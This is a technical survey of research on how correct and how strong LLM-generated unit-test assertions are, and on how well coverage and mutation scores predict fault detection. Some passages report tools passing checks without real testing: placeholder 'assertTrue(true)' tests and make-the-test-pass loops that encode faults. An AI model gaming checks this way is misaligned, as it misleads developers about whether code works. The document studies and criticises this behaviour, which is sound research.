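In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) recorded the tests that two coverage-driven tools, CoverUp and CoverAgent, kept and rejected. CoverAgent, an open-source program modelled on TestGen-LLM, also discourages the model from writing more tests like those that failed. For comparison, the researchers included GitHub Copilot, which at the time wrote tests without running them.

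Each tool received 287 faulty programs that students had written for four introductory Python assignments. The generated tests were then run on both the student's program and a reference implementation.

| Outcome | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a final suite | 287 | 287 | 91 |
| Fault-revealing suites | 194 (67.6%) | 0 | 0 |
| Fault-enforcing suites | 12 (4.2%) | 171 (59.6%) | 62 (68.1%) |
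| Suites that passed on both programs | 15 (5.2%) | 116 (40.4%) | 29 (31.9%) |
| Suites that failed on both programs | 66 (23.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected candidates that revealed the fault | – | 470 | 400 |
| Rejected candidates that failed on both programs | – | 1,296 | 235 |

The most direct evidence comes from 870 candidates that failed on the student's program but passed on the reference. The two tools generated these candidates and rejected them all. The underlying model, GPT-4o, could often write a correct assertion for these simple assignments even when given faulty code.

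The contrast between 4.2% and 59.6% exaggerates the effect of filtering because the percentages describe whole suites. A Copilot suite with one fault-revealing test and one fault-enforcing test fails on both programs, so it does not count as fault-enforcing. But even if all 66 Copilot suites that failed on both programs contained a fault-enforcing test, the total would be 78, less than half of CoverAgent's 171. Some of the remaining difference could come from the number of tests, since CoverAgent made up to five rounds of attempts and one bad test is enough to make a suite fault-enforcing.

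CoverUp's 68.1% counts only the programs for which it produced a suite. It produced none for 196 programs because its repairs failed, so its 62 fault-enforcing suites correspond to 22% of all the programs. Producing no suite is safer than producing one that enforces a fault, although it does not help the developer find the fault.

Filtering can also leave a fault untested. For more than three years, the Python mathematics library SymPy omitted the initial dot from the Morse code for the digit 1. Mathews and Nagappan ran CoverUp and CoverAgent on that version, and both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1. The final tests therefore contained no assertion about the digit's code, right or wrong.

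In another example, unrelated to assertions, a date function in the web framework Django crashed on certain dates with time zones. The tools reached high coverage and stopped before testing different time zones.

### Hidden faults in real projects

Student programs are short, and their faults are often obvious. Charoosaei and colleagues studied larger projects, using 145 pull requests from SciPy, the quantum computing framework Qiskit and the data analysis library pandas. They treated each merged pull request as correct and inserted small faults into the functions it had changed, producing 60,780 mutants.

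They then removed every mutant that the project's own tests detected, since a developer would probably have noticed such a fault before merging. To exclude equivalent mutants, they kept a mutant only if a model could write, within eight attempts, a test that distinguished it from the original. This left 17,538 mutants.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each mutant, as if for a developer who did not know about the fault. The researchers gave it the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the differences between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed and ran the changed lines. If the final test failed but ran those lines, the researchers kept it for analysis, although an ordinary tool would have discarded it.

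| Class of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 90 (2.6%) | 81 (2.4%) | 455 (4.8%) |
| Fault-enforcing | 587 (16.9%) | 281 (8.4%) | 1,614 (16.9%) |
| Weak | 2,251 (64.6%) | 2,333 (69.5%) | 3,961 (41.4%) |
| Invalid | 555 (15.9%) | 660 (19.7%) | 3,548 (37.0%) |

There were between 3.5 and 6.5 fault-enforcing tests for every fault-revealing one. An ordinary pass filter would remove all the fault-revealing tests, along with the invalid ones. Of the remaining tests, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas would be fault-enforcing, and the rest would be weak.

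The 8% to 17% rate of fault-enforcing tests applies only to code with a hidden fault. If one pull request in ten contained such a fault, for example, fault-enforcing tests would make up roughly 1% to 2% of all generated tests before filtering.

In one odd fault-enforcing test, the model required an ordinary call to a SciPy function to raise an error. The function accepts an optional optimiser and should work without one, but the inserted fault reversed the check for a missing optimiser, so the call failed. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing tests. Excluding these tests, fault-enforcing tests were still 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones.

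Charoosaei and colleagues next followed the fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests for up to 14 months in each project. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the corrected code. In almost all other cases, a later change had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests detected the fault at some point in 36% of cases in SciPy, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

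The persistence figure is partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers put the same fault back into the code after each later pull request and nobody in the simulation was looking for it. The result shows that routine changes to the surrounding code seldom disturb a test that enforces the fault, but not how long real developers would take to find the fault or whether they would then correct the test.

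Faults also rarely interfered with one another. When the researchers combined up to 24 of them in one codebase, the other faults stopped a test from accepting its own fault in at most 0.4% of runs. They describe this as a deliberately harsh stress test, not a model of how faults build up in practice.

The study's share of fault-revealing tests may also be too high for real code. The faults were small artificial edits, such as a changed operator or constant, and real mistakes may be larger or harder to recognise. The selection favoured faults that a model can detect, and many of the faults the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic.

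The study used only one model. A stronger model might detect more faults, but it might also be better at following the instruction to make a test pass, which would produce more fault-enforcing tests.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the model's first answer from that of the loop. A test could begin as fault-revealing and become fault-enforcing after the model received an error message. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend evaluating methods that do not require tests to pass, which would show how much the first answer and the loop each contribute. Copilot's results on the student programs suggest that the requirement matters a great deal when the intended behaviour is easy to guess. The intended behaviour is often harder to guess in a large scientific library, so removing the requirement might help less there.

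### The cost of reporting failing tests

Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that a tool could show failing tests to a developer as possible evidence of a fault. But most failing tests may be wrong. In the study's data, for each test that revealed a fault, there were about six invalid tests in SciPy and eight in Qiskit and pandas.

For the student programs, the tools produced fewer invalid candidates per fault-revealing one. Mathews and Nagappan found a ratio of about three to one for CoverAgent, while CoverUp's rejected candidates included more fault-revealing tests than invalid ones.

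But all of these tests were written for code the researchers knew was faulty. When the code is correct, every failing test is a false alarm. Suppose one change in ten has a hidden fault, and tests for correct changes fail as often as the invalid tests did in SciPy, about 16% of the time. Out of 1,000 tests, two or three would reveal a fault and about 160 would be wrong. A developer would have to investigate about 60 wrong tests for each fault, unless the tool had another way to tell the two apart.

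## How to measure whether assertions are correct

Two studies can run the same tests and publish very different error rates, because the rate depends on what the researchers compare the assertions with and on what they count. A careful measurement has four steps:

1. Choose a standard for the right answer: one reference implementation, several independent ones, or the judgement of people who have read the requirements.
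2. Choose a unit to count, which can be the assertion, the test or the whole suite.
3. Sort the failures into compile failures, crashes and wrong expected values.
4. Report how many faults the tests detect beside how many of the tests are correct.

### The standard

The easiest way to check generated assertions is to run them on the code under test and count every failure as an error, as Bhatia and colleagues did. This measures disagreement with what the code actually does, so if the code has a fault, a test that reveals the fault is counted as an error and a test that expects the faulty behaviour is counted as correct.

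*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) compares oracles generated by five models with both the program's behaviour and an oracle derived from a business requirement. The researchers wrote a requirement for each of ten real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java projects. The generated oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program, so scoring them against the program alone would have made them look worse. Ten bugs are too few to show how large the difference usually is.

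### Fidelity and kill rate

When several programs for the same task are available, some right and some wrong, researchers can score a whole test suite on them. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, by Liang, Gan and colleagues, uses two measures:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{accepted programs that pass the suite}}{\text{all accepted programs}}$$

$$\text{kill rate} = \frac{\text{faulty programs that fail the suite}}{\text{all faulty programs}}$$

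A program passes a suite only if it passes every test. The programs come from programming contests, where a website runs each submission on hidden tests and accepts or rejects it. Acceptance is strong evidence, but not proof, that a program is correct. The kill rate resembles a mutation score, except that the faults are real mistakes.

For the `fee` function, suppose there are three accepted programs. Two return 5 for an order total of −20, and the third raises an error, since the shop's rule does not cover negative totals. There are also four faulty programs:

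- One uses `total > 100`.
- One leaves out the membership rule and raises an error for negative totals.
- One leaves out the order-size rule.
- One charges 6 instead of 5.

| Assertions in the suite | Fidelity | Kill rate |
|---|---|---|
| `fee(100, True) == 5` | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| `fee(100, True) == 0` | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| `fee(-20, False) == 5` | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| `fee(50, False) == 5`, `fee(50, True) == 0` and `fee(100, False) == 0` | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

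The top and bottom suites both have a perfect kill rate, but the top one fails every faulty program only because it fails every program, including the correct ones. A suite that expected a fee of 9,000 would also have a perfect kill rate. A kill rate is therefore meaningful only when the fidelity is also known.

Adding the incorrect assertion `fee(100, True) == 5` to the bottom suite would reduce its fidelity from 3 of 3 to 0 of 3 and leave its kill rate at 100%.

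### One reference implementation or several

The assertion `fee(-20, False) == 5` shows how relying on a single reference can mislead. If the reference is one of the two programs that return 5, the test looks correct. The faulty program, which lacks the membership rule, fails the test because it rejects negative totals, as one of the accepted programs does. The test therefore appears to detect the missing rule, although it does not test membership.

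Liang and colleagues measured how much such cases distort results. They had two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, write up to three tests at a time for contest problems. Each prompt contained the problem statement and up to three examples, but no solution.

On 114 tasks not used to develop the method, the models' expected outputs matched those of a panel of three accepted programs 27.79% and 50.12% of the time, respectively. These figures cover only inputs on which all three programs ran and agreed, a restriction that favours the models. On the 142 development tasks, the rates were 44.16% and 58.90%.

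The researchers then replaced the models' expected outputs with the output of one accepted program. They compared the models' original tests with those produced by a method they call evolution, which makes small changes to the inputs to create more candidate tests. With these expected outputs, evolution raised the kill rate by 10.58 to 13.38 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

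After the researchers removed the tests on which the other accepted programs crashed or disagreed, the gain from evolution fell to between −1.47 and 2.18 points. Relying on a single reference had inflated the gain by 9.46 to 14.85 points.

The correction also changed which method looked best. With the same number of candidates, asking the model for more tests beat evolution by 6.01 to 18.83 points. A developer who relied on one reference could have chosen evolution for gains that mostly came from invalid inputs.

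Using a second accepted program removed most of the inflation and reduced the apparent gain to about 4 points. Liang and colleagues chose their tests before they ran the other programs, so the panel could not influence the selection. They also used one group of faulty programs to choose tests and another to calculate the kill rate.

This method suits contest problems, which often have many independent solutions. A shop usually has only one program that calculates shipping.

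### Human judgement

Disagreement among accepted programs does not prove that a test is wrong. To find out how often such tests are wrong, Liang and colleagues gave 300 of the disputed inputs to two doctoral students in software engineering. The students worked separately, using the problem statements, and did not know which method had produced an input or how any program had handled it.

After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, Liang and colleagues estimated that both students would judge 94.41% of the disputed inputs invalid and 3.60% valid. In the sample itself, both students judged 18 inputs valid. They also worked out the expected outputs for these inputs, and their answers supported the original reference in 13 cases. The researchers therefore recommend settling disputes by checking the written problem statement.

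About 28% of the disputed tests that came from asking the model again had valid inputs, compared with about 2% of those from evolution. Discarding every disputed test therefore probably removed more good tests from the first method, so its lead may be larger than measured. However, the students saw only 50 disputed inputs from that method.

People do less well when they judge an assertion that a model has already written. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a description and a postcondition, which is a statement relating the function's inputs to its result that must hold on every call. The programmers judged correct postconditions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, which is about chance. They were equally confident in both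 cases.

One function returned a sorted list of the distinct elements that two lists share. A postcondition written for it looked plausible but was incorrect because it kept duplicates from the first list. For `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returned `[1]`, but the postcondition required `[1, 1]`.

If programmers with these accuracy rates reviewed 100 assertions, 40 of them incorrect, they would approve about 44 of the 60 correct assertions and 20 of the 40 incorrect ones. The review would reduce the share of incorrect assertions only from 40% to 31%, and it would reject about a quarter of the correct ones.

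Explanations written by a model did not help the programmers overall. Poor explanations made them less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than they were with no explanation.

An assertion such as `fee(100, True) == 0` is easier to judge than a postcondition that covers every input, so these rates may make ordinary unit tests seem harder to judge than they are. The programmers also judged each postcondition against code they had been told was correct, not against requirements alone. Still, it is safer for reviewers to work out the expected result before they see anyone else's answer, as the doctoral students did.

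### Assertions, tests and suites

Suppose a suite has ten tests with two assertions each, and one of the 20 assertions is incorrect. The error rate is 5% of assertions, 10% of tests or 100% of suites. All three are accurate, but the assertion rate describes how well the model predicts results, while the suite rate shows how often a developer can use the output without changes.

The share of correct expected outputs can be much higher than the share of fully correct suites, even when the suites are small. On the external tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's suites had at most three tests each. Its expected outputs matched the panel's about half the time, but the panel confirmed every test in only 5.07% of the suites. Some of that drop comes from invalid inputs, which also disqualify a suite.

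Counting assertions takes more work than counting tests. A failed assertion usually ends its test, so researchers have to run each assertion separately to count them all.

A model's correctness rate depends on how the results are averaged. MultiFileTest (Wang et al.) calculates the share of correct tests in each project and then averages those shares, which gives 59% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on JavaScript. Pooling all the tests gives 49%, because projects with many tests then count for more and the model did worse on them.

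### Compile failures, crashes and wrong expected values

A test can fail before it reaches its assertion. *TESTBENCH* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2024) sorted failures by stage. Each model wrote ten tests for every combination of 108 Java functions and three kinds of prompt, or 3,240 tests in total. About half of GPT-4's tests did not compile. Of the 1,573 that ran, 729 passed, 180 crashed and 664 failed an assertion.

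Depending on the denominator, those 664 failures give three different error rates:

| Denominator | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that ran and failed | 78% (474 of 607) | 79% (664 of 844) |
| Tests that ran | 33% (474 of 1,421) | 42% (664 of 1,573) |
| All generated tests | 15% (474 of 3,240) | 20% (664 of 3,240) |

*No More Manual Tests?* (2023), an early study of ChatGPT, found that assertion errors caused 85.5% of failed executions. This percentage excludes tests that passed, so it is not the share of ChatGPT's assertions that were wrong.

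The best measure of whether assertions are correct is usually the share of tests with correct expected values among those that ran, because a test that did not compile gives no information about its expected values. But this share can be misleading when comparing two models or two prompts if different tests ran for each.

In *XREPOTEST* (2026), when the prompt included more context, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's errors from invented functions and interfaces on Ruby code fell from 49.78% to 32.74%, but its logic and assertion errors rose from 37.48% to 47.41%. These seem to be shares of all tests, since the error categories add up to less than 100%. Logic and assertion errors may have risen because more tests ran far enough to fail an assertion, rather than because the model became worse at predicting results.

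Repairing mechanical errors by hand, as Wang and colleagues did in MultiFileTest, reduces this problem. These are the shares of correct Python tests for four of their models:

| Model | Before repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 77% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 92% |
| GPT-o1 | 60% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 83% |

Gemini 3.0 Pro had a clear lead before the repairs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly ahead afterwards. Most of the original gap came from import errors and similar slips. The figures before repairs measure the tests as a developer would receive them, while those after repairs come closer to measuring whether the assertions are correct. After repairs, the most common error was a mismatch between the expected and actual values.

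Coding agents, which can run and correct their own tests, are good at removing compile errors and crashes. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the assertions in their tests also improve. It compares three coding agents with six models working alone, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 165 tasks in Java and Python. The tests use mock objects, which stand in for something the code depends on, such as a bank's payment service.

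The agents produced many more Java tests that ran, but their mock objects and assertions did not match the developers' reference tests more closely overall, and the tests were no better at detecting faults in how the code used its dependencies. More time helped the agents get tests to run but did not make the mocks behave more like those in the reference tests.

One of the paper's examples shows how a test that runs can miss such a fault. A payment function should try again if the bank's service times out, and stop once a payment succeeds. A faulty version sends another payment request after one has succeeded. Both versions report success, so an assertion about the final result passes on both. If the first request times out and the second succeeds, an assertion that the function contacted the bank exactly twice would fail on the faulty version.

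### Coverage from passing tests

Some researchers, including Pasternak and colleagues, calculate coverage from passing tests only. *EvoGPT* (Broide and Stern, 2025) defines line coverage, branch coverage and mutation score this way and calls them measures "of correct tests".

Suppose a suite for the correct version of `fee` has two tests. One asserts `fee(100, True) == 5` and fails, and the other asserts `fee(50, False) == 5` and passes. Ordinary statement coverage is 100%, because the failing test runs all six statements. Coverage from passing tests is 67%, because the passing test runs only four.

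This measure is an improvement when the code is correct, but on faulty code it has the same flaw as a filter that keeps only passing tests. EvoGPT searches for the test suite with the highest weighted score, which is 50% mutation score, 30% branch coverage and 20% line coverage. Since all three are calculated from passing tests, keeping a test that exposes an existing fault doesn't raise the score.

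Coverage from passing tests can also hide how many tests failed. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's passing tests averaged 92.51% line coverage. That average describes only about a fifth of the tests GPT-4 wrote, because it excludes failing tests and passing tests that never called the function under test. Coverage figures should be reported with the number of tests they describe.

### The dummy pass rate

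A correct assertion may still be too weak to be useful. Running the tests on an obviously wrong program, as Pasternak and colleagues did with their stubs, is a quick way to find the weakest ones. *ProgramBench* defines the dummy pass rate as the share of a task's tests that such a program passes.

The benchmark's tests compare a model's rebuilt program with the original. A coding agent wrote the tests while trying to raise line coverage. Without further checks, a dummy program passed 18.5% of them on average. The researchers then added an automatic check for weak assertions and had the agent revise every test the check flagged. This reduced the dummy pass rate to 3.7%, and the researchers deleted the tests that a dummy program could still pass.

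Four leading models' pass rates were 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, although the models' ranking stayed the same. Weak assertions had made all the models' programs look better than they were.

The dummy pass rate does not measure whether assertions are correct. The incorrect assertion `fee(100, True) == 5` fails on a dummy version of `fee` that always returns 0, so by this measure it counts as a strong test. ProgramBench excludes such assertions by also requiring every test to pass on the original program. Even then, a dummy pass rate of zero shows only that the tests fail on a program that does almost nothing right.

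### BlindSpotEval

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures both correctness and strength with a method called BlindSpotEval. It tests four models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, with four ways of generating tests. Each combination produced one test file for each of 895 complex Java functions, giving 14,320 files. The paper treats the original functions as correct.

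| Outcome | Test files | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and went on to the strength measurements | 10,329 | 72.1% |
| Did not compile | 1,437 | 10.0% |
| Placeholder with an empty assertion | 1,073 | 7.5% |
| Crashed, timed out or failed in another way | 761 | 5.3% |
| Wrong expected result | 623 | 4.4% |
| Unclassified | 97 | 0.7% |

The paper reports wrong expected results in 15.6% of the 3,991 excluded files, which is 4.4% of everything the models wrote.

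All 1,073 placeholders came from Panta, one of the four test-generation methods, which uses a tool that repairs its own output. They contained the assertion `assertTrue(true)`, which passes whatever the function does. A simple pass rate would count them as successes, and the paper's 80.3% successful execution rate includes them. Shi and colleagues excluded them before measuring strength.

Panta produced none of the 623 files with wrong expected results, since its other 27 excluded files were unclassified. The other three ways of generating tests therefore had an error rate of 5.8%. Panta's rate of zero may reflect its repairs more than its models' first answers. If Panta used a placeholder when it could not produce a passing test, some incorrect assertions may not have been counted.

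The 4.4% rate is low partly because the models could read the function that their assertions were judged against. If the function had a fault and the test copied it, the file still counted as correct. The files that did not compile may also contain incorrect assertions that never ran.

To measure the strength of the assertions, Shi and colleagues changed what a function returned and checked whether an assertion failed. A whole number went up by one, for example, and an empty list gained an element. They also replaced the type of exception, the error a function raises when something goes wrong. They then calculated

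$$\text{oracle strength} = \frac{\text{changes that an assertion detected}}{\text{changes to results that the test reached}}.$$

A change that only made the test crash earned no credit. The score also excluded results that the test never reached, since a better assertion could not have helped there.

In `fee`, the change would replace `return rate` with `return rate + 1`. The assertion `fee(100, True) == 0` fails on the changed function, so it gets the full score, although it detected only one of six mutants in the earlier example. Its weakness is its choice of inputs, which oracle strength does not measure. The assertion `fee(100, True) != 5` gets zero because it still passes on the changed function.

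| What the researchers changed | Oracle strength |
|---|---|
| True-or-false result | 0.899 |
| Constant from a fixed list, or a class | 0.868 |
| Text | 0.862 |
| Object | 0.800 |
| Number | 0.781 |
| List or other collection | 0.710 |
| Type of exception | 0.625 |

The score for objects combines two very different results. When the researchers replaced an object with nothing, the assertions detected 1,339 of 1,620 changes (82.7%). When they kept the object but filled it with default values, the assertions detected only 53 of 163 (32.5%). Many tests evidently checked that an object existed but not what it contained. Similarly, a test that accepts any exception does not check whether the function raised the right one.

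These scores come from 6,682 of the 10,329 files that passed. The others tested private functions or produced no usable data on the changes. A high score means that an assertion would fail if the result changed, but the expected result could still be wrong.

The inputs were weaker than the assertions. The tests tried a negative number in only 23.8% of the places where one was possible, and a missing value in 34.8%. They seldom checked error-handling code, and detected only 10% of the changes that removed it. For `fee`, such a suite might check ordinary orders precisely but never try a total of −20.

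### Published error rates

*DeCon* (Yu, 2025) measured assertions for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) counted how often a model produced at least one valid assertion for a test prefix (the set-up and the call).

| Study | Model | Unit | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues, 2023 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Assertions in tests that compiled | Project's code, or ChatGPT's rewritten version of it | 28% to 58% incorrect |
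| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | Tests that ran | Project's code | 42% failed an assertion |
| *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, 2024 | Best result in the study | Test prefixes | At least one valid assertion | Up to 97.34% succeeded |
| Yu, 2025 | Four models | Assertions | Benchmark's solution | Over 62% incorrect |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Python tests, averaged by project | Project's code | 23% incorrect, or 10% after repairs |
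| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B | Expected outputs for agreed inputs | Three accepted programs | 72% and 50% did not match |
| *XREPOTEST*, 2026 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Tests, apparently including those that did not compile | No logic or assertion error | 9% to 47% failed, depending on language and prompt |
| Shi and colleagues, 2026 | Four models, including GPT-5.4 | Test files | Original function | 4.4% had a wrong expected result |

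The drop in this table from 62% in Yu's study to 4.4% in Shi and colleagues' may not reflect a steep improvement, because the studies used different measures. Yu counted individual assertions, while Shi and colleagues counted whole files, including those that never compiled. Shi and colleagues' models could also copy expected values from the code that served as the standard, while Liang and colleagues' much smaller models had only a problem statement to work from. These differences could account for much of the gap, in either direction.

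The 97.34% figure is not an error rate, because a model succeeds by that measure even if four of the five assertions it writes for a prefix are wrong, which is an error rate of 80%.

Measuring a trend would require old and new models to write tests for the same code, with the tests judged by the same standard and errors counted in the same unit. MultiFileTest comes closest to this. On its 20 Python projects, after repairs, the share of incorrect tests was 36% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 26% for GPT-4 Turbo and 10% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. This suggests that models have improved, but not steadily, since the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than Gemini 3.0 Pro, with 8%. The comparison does not include the strongest models of late 2026, and the older results are not enough to estimate their error rate.

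## When a coverage or mutation score is informative

Statement coverage and mutation scores might predict how many faults a test suite will catch, even though neither measures whether the suite's assertions are correct. Researchers check this by scoring many suites, counting the faults each one detects and calculating the correlation between score and fault count.

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Kendall's τ compares the suites in pairs. If τ is 0.5, the suite with the higher score also catches more faults in 75% of pairs, ignoring ties. In this section, a coefficient below 0.4 is weak, one from 0.4 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything higher is strong.

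### Coverage and the size of a suite

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five Java systems of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests, 1,000 at each of several fixed sizes, and measured how many mutants each suite killed.

Inozemtseva and Holmes found a τ of 0.81 to 0.95 between statement coverage and the mutation score across suites of all sizes. But a suite of 1,000 tests runs more code and kills more mutants than a suite of ten, so the two numbers would rise together even if coverage had no predictive value of its own. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. It dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

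Two single-test suites for the `fee` function show how coverage can mislead when size is equal:

| Test | Statements run | Mutants killed | Mutants killed among those on lines the test ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(100, True) == 0` | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| `fee(50, False) == 5` | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 |

The last two columns are the raw and normalised mutation scores, in that order. With suite size fixed, coverage generally correlated moderately with the raw score and weakly with the normalised score. The normalised score leaves out code that the suite never ran, which is the code that coverage is meant to identify. The weak correlation therefore means that suites with higher coverage did not test the code they ran much more thoroughly than suites with lower coverage.

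Inozemtseva and Holmes advised against using coverage as a quality target but recommended it for finding under-tested code. One limitation is that they treated every mutant that survived the developers' full suite as equivalent, which excluded up to 35% of a system's mutants.

### Mutation scores and real faults

Mutants are artificial, so a suite that kills many of them might still miss real mistakes. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) found in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* that mutant detection correlated with the detection of 357 real faults, independently of coverage, but they did not control for suite size.

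Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) controlled for test suite size in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, which used real faults in C and Java programs. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 when it was fixed.

A weak correlation over the whole range of scores can hide a benefit at the highest scores. Papadakis and colleagues also compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with random suites of the same size. Among the faults for which the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to detect the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 in the C programs. The top suites did not do significantly better on 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults.

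According to the researchers, most of the score was noise because only about 1% of mutants behaved much like the real fault. A developer can still learn something from individual surviving mutants. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analyzed almost 15 million mutants at Google. It also examined past fixes of serious faults and found that mutation testing would have reported a surviving mutant, which could have helped developers prevent the bug.

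### Assertions and checked coverage

Suite size and coverage don't measure how much a test checks. Zhang and Mesbah (2015), in *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, kept all the tests in five Java projects but deleted different numbers of assertions at random. The correlation between the number of assertions left and the mutation score was 0.93 to 0.98. Some correlation was inevitable, since deleting an assertion can't make a test kill more mutants.

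A test can kill a mutant through a failed assertion or a crash, and a crash needs no assertion. When Zhang and Mesbah compared suites whose assertions depended on the same amount of code, the correlation (τ) between statement coverage and mutants killed was 0.50 to 0.76 for all killed mutants, but only 0.01 to 0.63 for those killed by assertions. Much of the correlation with coverage therefore came from tests that made the faulty program crash.

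Checked coverage, the measure that Zhang and Mesbah held fixed, is the share of statements that influence a value an assertion checks. Schuler and Zeller (2011) introduced it in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*. To compute it, a tool records one run of the tests and traces each checked value backwards through the statements that produced it and the conditions that allowed those statements to run.

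For `assert fee(100, True) == 0`, the returned value comes from the second `rate = 0`, which ran because the total was at least 100. That assignment overwrote the results of `rate = 5` and the membership rule. Only three of the six statements influenced the answer, so checked coverage is 50% although statement coverage is 100%. The other three include the membership rule, which this test cannot check.

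In seven Java projects, average statement coverage was 67% and average checked coverage was 43%. One test of a parser in the XML library Jaxen ran 83% of the parser's statements but had no assertions, so its checked coverage was 0%. Adding an assertion that the result was not null raised checked coverage to 65%.

That jump also shows a weakness of the measure, because a parser could return a wrong result and still satisfy the new assertion. Checked coverage is 50% for the exact assertion `fee(100, True) == 0`, the weak assertion `!= 5` and the incorrect assertion `== 5`. BlindSpotEval's oracle strength can at least distinguish the exact assertion from the weak one.

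Checked coverage can also be too low. It ignores conditions that prevented a statement from running, so `fee(50, False) == 5` scores only two of six statements, although the test would detect a mistake in either `if`.

Schuler and Zeller deleted assertions from test suites to see which measures would change. When they removed 75% of the assertions, checked coverage fell by 23% on average and the mutation score by 14%. When they removed all of them, the suites still killed 54% of the mutants they had originally killed, mostly through crashes. Tests that check very little can therefore still achieve a respectable mutation score.

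Checked coverage needs only one run of the tests, but tracing is slow. In Schuler and Zeller's experiment, checked coverage took less time than a fast mutation tool on four projects and more on three. *State Field Coverage* (2025) still lists the computation required for checked coverage and mutation testing as a drawback. Kapfhammer, describing work with Maton and McMinn (2025), uses the term "oracle gap" for code that tests run but no assertion checks. Their tool, GapGrep, offers three ways to find such code.

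### Tests written by language models

The earlier studies used tests from developers or from older test-generation tools. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the analyses with tests written by language models. They selected 318 Java functions from Defects4J, each with a real fault and a corrected version.

For each function, eleven models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote one suite from the corrected version and another from the faulty version. Two of the models worked both with and without extended reasoning, making 13 model settings. The models produced 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests in total.

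A suite detected a fault if it contained at least one fault-revealing test. Models wrote tests either from the corrected code, where the old fault represented a mistake that a programmer might introduce later, or from the faulty code, where the tests had to expose a fault that was already there.

The researchers compared suites in three ways. First, they compared models, treating each setting as one data point with its average score and the share of faults it detected. Second, they compared suites from the same model by repeatedly drawing its suites for 100 random functions. Third, they made the same kind of draws from all the models' suites mixed together.

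These are the values of r between each score and the share of real faults detected. The scores are averages that give every function equal weight:

| Code the model saw | Comparison | Coverage, size not fixed | Coverage, size fixed | Raw mutation score, size not fixed | Raw mutation score, size fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Across models | 0.57 to 0.86 | 0.10 to 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.83 |
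| Corrected | All models mixed | 0.37 to 0.39 | Weak | 0.48 | Weak |
| Corrected | Within one model | Typically below 0.2 | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Faulty | All three | Weak | Weak | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The paper describes the weak results in words and leaves their coefficients to its published data.

The comparison across models gave the only strong correlations. To fix the size, the researchers kept a random three, five or ten tests from each suite. They also calculated pooled scores, which add up the statements or mutants of all the functions, so that a few long functions can dominate. An asterisk marks a coefficient that was not statistically significant at the 5% level:

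| Score | Calculation | All tests | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Average | 0.62 | 0.21* | 0.53* | 0.59 |
| Statement coverage | Pooled | 0.62 | 0.38* | 0.69 | 0.50* |
| Branch coverage | Average | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Branch coverage | Pooled | 0.54* | 0.35* | 0.18* | 0.35* |
| Modified condition coverage | Average | 0.57 | 0.10* | 0.55* | 0.59 |
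| Modified condition coverage | Pooled | 0.50* | −0.18* | 0.10* | 0.12* |
| Raw mutation score | Average | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
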